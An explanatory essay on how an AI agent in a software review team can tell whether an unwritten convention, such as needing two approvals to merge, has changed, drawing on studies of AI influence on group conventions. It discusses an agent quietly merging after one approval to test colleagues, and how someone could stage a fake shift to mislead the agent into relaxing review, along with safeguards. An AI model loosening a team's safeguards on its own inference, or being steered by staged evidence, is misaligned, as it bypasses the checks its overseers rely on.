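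A silent trial takes the least attention but also gives the agent the least information. Suppose the agent is 70 per cent sure of the new practice and merges a spelling fix without comment. If the old rule still stood, there would be a 9 per cent chance of an objection, so the agent's confidence rises only to 72 per cent when no one objects. If adding a note raised that chance to 45 per cent, its confidence would rise to 81 per cent. A silent trial also tests colleagues without their knowledge, which they may resent.

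The agent should usually ask the first reviewer whether one approval is enough for the four-line fix. It should record the answer with its date and scope, because permission to merge an error message fix with one approval doesn't apply to changes in the payment code. It can state its assumption and merge spelling corrections without asking, since a question would be more disruptive than the likely mistake.

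The balance between asking and guessing can change as the team gets to know the agent. Several of Qadri's participants thought an agent should earn its independence through small tasks, and one team limited the agent to low-stakes work where they could correct its mistakes. A new agent might therefore ask more often at first, recording its guess and how sure it is before colleagues answer. If they confirm about nine in ten of the guesses it was 90 per cent sure of, its estimates are sound enough to use in the calculation. If they confirm only six in ten, it should keep asking even when it is confident.

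## Can an AI member shift the group's conventions, or be misled by a staged shift?

Whether the agent in the code-review team asks or guesses, it eventually has to merge its own changes. Its colleagues see how it does this and use what they see to judge what the team accepts. When the agent reads the team's record a week later, that record may partly reflect its own influence.

### How the agent's own merges feed back

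Suppose the team merges 20 small changes a week, ten by the five engineers and ten by the agent. The engineers merge three of their ten after one approval. If the agent keeps getting two approvals for each of its changes, 15 per cent of the week's merges have a single approval. If it starts merging after one, that share rises to 65 per cent, although the engineers are doing nothing differently.

An agent that counted its own merges as evidence would badly mislead itself, because they only record what it had already decided to do. Suppose again that an author merges after one approval with probability 0.1 under the old convention and 0.8 under the new one. Starting from even odds, the engineers' ten merges favour the old convention by about 73 to 1. Adding the agent's ten merges changes the odds to about 15 million to 1 in favour of the new one.

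The agent should leave them out, but that isn't enough, because the engineers also respond to what they see. Suppose that, left to themselves, they would merge 30 per cent of small changes after one approval. Each week, they give equal weight to this inclination and to the whole team's share in the week before. If *h* is the engineers' share of single approvals and *a* is the agent's, the engineers' share in the next week is

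*h′* = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (*h* + *a*)/2.

It settles at *h* = 0.2 + *a*/3. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the agent does | Engineers' single approvals | Whole team's single approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Always gets two approvals | 20% | 10% |
| Matches the engineers' share | 30% | 30% |
| Always merges after one | 53% | 77% |

In the last row, an agent that ignored its own merges would still see a share of 53 per cent, above the 42 per cent at which pooled evidence starts to favour the new convention. But the agent itself caused 23 of those 53 points. Keeping to the old rule also influences the engineers, who then follow the new convention less often than they would on their own.

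The agent could check for this effect by going back to two approvals for a few weeks. In this model, the engineers' share would fall from 53 per cent to about 21 per cent within three weeks. If it stayed near 53 per cent, the engineers would probably be following the practice for their own reasons.

Copies of the agent raise the same problem. Suppose three copies read the same merge log and all start merging after one approval. The agent could have predicted this from its own reasoning, so their merges are almost no evidence of what the people accept. If it treated the copies as three independent colleagues, it would wrongly multiply the odds of the new convention by 8 three times, or by 512. A copy can still pass on something new, such as a remark an engineer made to it in private. The agent should count that remark as evidence once, however many copies repeat it.

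### What AI teammates do to human teams

People pick up habits from AI systems, at least in their choice of words. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two randomised experiments. In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints. One version of the chatbot suggested warm replies and the other formal ones. Each participant then discussed the work for about five minutes with a human interviewer, who didn't know which version they had used.

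Each of the participants' remarks contained an average of 3.00 words that their own chatbot had used. To allow for words that anyone doing the task would use, the researchers compared the same remarks with what the other version of the chatbot had written for someone else, and found an average of 2.79 matching words. The effect is small, about one extra word in every five remarks, but it appeared when participants were talking to a person and the chatbot was no longer present.

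The second experiment is closer to a change of convention. Twenty teams (69 people) spent 40 minutes on a puzzle while an AI voice gave recorded hints. The researchers tracked whether teams adopted the voice's names for objects in the puzzle, for example by switching from "diamonds" to "gems". After the voice mentioned one of the main objects, teams' use of the voice's term for it rose by about 6 percentage points, compared with objects the voice hadn't mentioned. The rise was about 10 points when the hints were helpful and 2 when they weren't, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among teams given unhelpful hints, use of the voice's terms for minor objects still rose by about 11 points.

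Teams also talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned, and members' reports of a shared understanding of the task varied with the version of the voice they heard. Every team had an AI voice, however, so the experiment can't show how teams without one would have developed. Most participants (77 per cent) didn't regard the AI as a teammate. The agent in the code-review team therefore can't assume that it has no influence just because its colleagues treat it as a tool. But a team loses nothing by changing a word, and Riedl and colleagues didn't test whether people would drop a rule that protects them.

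The number of AI members matters too. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and agents into groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, members described the same tangram to a new random partner, and they earned more when the two descriptions were more alike. People knew that a partner might be an AI agent but not which partners were.

| Share of agents | Similarity of final descriptions | Who moved further towards the other side |
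|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | Agents, though the difference could be chance |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 0.73 | People |

A few agents helped the group agree on a description in the people's style, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit". A larger share of agents disrupted agreement because neither side fully adapted to the other. When agents made up 75 per cent of the group, it agreed again, but on words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical", and the people in it were less satisfied with the result. Measuring only how strongly members agreed would have shown little difference between the group with a few agents and the group with 75 per cent.

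The agents influenced the group partly because they were similar to each other. Their descriptions were alike before anyone had interacted, and changed less than people's did in the early rounds. When agents made up a third of the group, the average agent contributed about one and a half times as much to the final vocabulary as the average person.

These results need repeating. Judging by the number of participants, there was only one group at each share, so some of the differences may be peculiar to those groups, and the last group included only six people. The groups also had no earlier convention to give up. Everyone in the experiment wrote equally often, whereas an agent in a software team may write far more than its colleagues. In the example above, the agent is one of six members but makes half the merges, so it may have more influence than its share of the membership suggests.

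Chen and colleagues found that people were less willing to adopt a description from a partner they took for an AI, except in the group where agents were the large majority. This reluctance could protect a team's conventions if people knew which members were agents, but they are poor at guessing. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), 905 people discussed a task in groups of three without being told that some teammates were AI agents. They identified only 31 per cent of the agents and mistook 28 per cent of their human teammates for AI.

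An AI member can also change how freely the others speak. In the same experiment, a contrarian agent lowered people's psychological safety (their sense that they could speak up without being punished) by about two thirds of a standard deviation. A supportive agent improved the quality of the discussion but didn't make people feel safer. If an agent argues with every merge, its colleagues might therefore stop objecting, and the agent might mistake their silence for consent. The discussions were between strangers and lasted ten minutes, so the effect could differ in an established team.

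### Conventions among language models

Groups of only language models can also form conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of a model played a naming game in changing pairs. Each picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent had a record of its last five interactions but no information that it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round.

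The groups favoured some letters even when single agents didn't. Given a choice between Q and M and no history, a Llama 3.1 agent picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with no preference. By its third interaction, it picked M 56.3 per cent of the time, because it reacted differently to mirror-image histories. Groups then tended to settle on M. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed which convention several copies would choose.

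Flint Ashery and colleagues next added committed minorities. The share needed to overturn a convention depended on the model and on which letter was already in place. It ranged from 2 per cent, or about one agent in a population of 48, to 67 per cent, which is a majority. The figure of about 25 per cent from experiments with people is therefore a poor guide to teams of AI agents.

Researchers disagree about whether these results show that the agents worked out a convention together. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may have recognised the naming game from their training text and reproduced its well-known outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the findings as genuine collective behaviour that varies between models.

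SILICA, Raad Bin Tareaf's set of tests for comparing groups of language models with groups of people, provides evidence on the dispute. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), Bin Tareaf ran a similar naming game with 12 small open-weight models. Six of them reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. In the five of these with full records, the agents chose the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 interactions, so they had no convention to negotiate.

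Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the names in a different order. Seven of the eight models in this test still agreed every time, but took about 1.5 to 2.5 times as long. The eighth agreed in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long. The five fast models settled on the same name as before, so they evidently shared a preference for the name itself as well as responding to its place in the list. With different orders, the agents did negotiate to some extent, but much faster than in the standard mathematical model of the game.

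This weakens the case that such groups build conventions from nothing, but it doesn't refute the earlier result from Flint Ashery and colleagues. They had already shuffled the letters for every agent, and two of their models reached agreement despite having no detectable preference among the ten letters at the start. Shared preferences did decide the outcome in another of their tests, where the agents could choose from the whole alphabet and always converged on "A". The agent in the code-review team may therefore see several AI colleagues adopt the same practice in the same week simply because they had the same preference all along.

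Bin Tareaf could estimate a critical mass for seven models. It was 20 per cent for two and 30 per cent or more for the other five, all outside the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. The seven models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

### Why one threshold won't do

A convention can be easy to replace with one alternative and very hard to replace with another. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass, the share of committed members needed to change a convention, for every pair in several sets of words. They used a mathematical model of large populations and checked it against simulations. In populations of a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3 per cent was enough to replace one emotion word with another, but the reverse change needed more than 63 per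 cent. For another pair, the figures were 21 and 29 per cent. In a few cases, the population abandoned its convention without any committed members.

Some populations that resisted a direct change to a new convention could still reach it through an intermediate one. Such routes were uncommon. Fewer than one in ten routes with a single intermediate step needed less total commitment than the direct change. But these indirect routes show why a team of agents that has withstood one kind of pressure may not withstand another.

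Committed agents' ability to shift a convention depends on their positions in the network as well as their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents whose behaviour they extracted from four language models. Each agent interacted only with a fixed set of neighbours, and a few had many more neighbours than the rest. The median critical mass was 3 per cent when committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they held the least-connected positions.

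For most of the models, populations were also easier to tip when agents had fixed neighbours than when anyone could meet anyone. With GPT-4o, the median share needed to overturn the less favoured word fell from 10 to 5 per cent on the sparsest network. With Llama 3.1, however, the share needed to overturn the more favoured word rose from 24 to 31 per cent. Passaro and colleagues conclude that tests on fully mixed groups can overstate how robust a convention is.

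The agents in all these simulations have short memories and don't know who their partners are, so they can't notice that the same member has promoted the new word five times, or that three of the word's supporters arrived yesterday. An agent in a working team can usually notice these things, so it has defences that the simulations leave out.

### When somebody stages the evidence

Someone who wants an agent to relax a rule can stage the behavior that the agent treats as evidence of a change. An agent that responds faster to real changes can be misled with less staged behavior. With a hazard rate of 0.02, two single approvals in a row were enough to persuade the agent in the code-review team. One impatient engineer could produce those in an afternoon, and the agent might then merge a change that the others wanted to check.

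*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that tested a staged shift on people. Each participant discussed a topic with three AI agents. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout, and in another, only one did. In a third, one agent opposed the participant at first, and the others joined it in later rounds until the opposing agents formed a new majority. To a participant, the third condition looks much like a group changing its mind, although the researchers had planned each switch.

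A shift can be staged without bad intentions. A manager might ask three engineers to try single approvals for a week, or one engineer might run several coding agents with the same instructions. In both cases, several authors change their behavior at about the same time, which would otherwise be good evidence of a tacit change, but one person's decision caused them all to do it.

### Safeguards

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of a safeguard by changing the agents' instructions in groups that were one third AI. Agents told to align with their partners had less influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence on the wording, and the group agreed about as well as before. Agents told to keep their own style had more influence on the ideas, and agreement fell by about 10 per cent. A team could therefore limit its agent's influence by telling it to accommodate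 others. But an agent that accommodates others more readily is probably also easier to mislead with a staged shift.

Labelling the agent's merges would let teammates discount them when judging what the team accepts. The evidence for this is indirect. Chen and colleagues asked participants who they thought was an AI, but didn't compare groups with labelled agents to groups with unlabelled ones.

None of these studies tests the defences an agent could build into its own reasoning about a changing convention. One is to weight members by their independence. Statisticians have a standard formula for observations that tend to agree: if *n* members' choices have an average correlation of *ρ*, they carry as much information as

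*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent members. Four copies of one model with a correlation of 0.9 count as 1.1 members. Four engineers with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.1. The agent would have to estimate the correlation from past behaviour, and it should raise the estimate if the members share a model, follow one manager's instruction or changed just after seeing the agent do so.

Standing is harder to use. The engineering lead's merges change others' expectations more than a newcomer's do, but if the agent counted them as equal to four other people's, anyone who controlled the lead's account could stage a convincing shift alone. Passaro and colleagues found that conventions were easiest to overturn from the best-connected positions, which suggests the same danger. It would be safer to limit how much any member's merges can count, and to use standing to decide who can confirm the change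 when the agent asks.

The agent can require breadth as well as frequency. For example, it might accept a new practice only when at least three of the five engineers have followed it, on different days and outside emergencies. Twenty merges by one engineer would fail this test, and so would a burst of merges on one afternoon. The test also delays recognition of real changes. If one more engineer adopts a change every two weeks, the agent won't recognise it until four weeks after the first did. A practice shared only by the two web developers would never pass, so the agent should apply a separate test to each subgroup. Three engineers acting on one manager's request would pass, so the agent still needs to check that they acted independently.

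Before joining a shift, the agent can report it. It might write, "Since 9 November, three of you have merged small fixes with one approval. I've kept to two so far. Should I change?" The others can then say if they never agreed to the change, or if the three merges were part of a trial. The report also records what the engineers did before the agent could influence them. Like any question about a tacit rule, it may settle or change the rule, so the agent should save it for shifts that affect many merges or weaken a protection.
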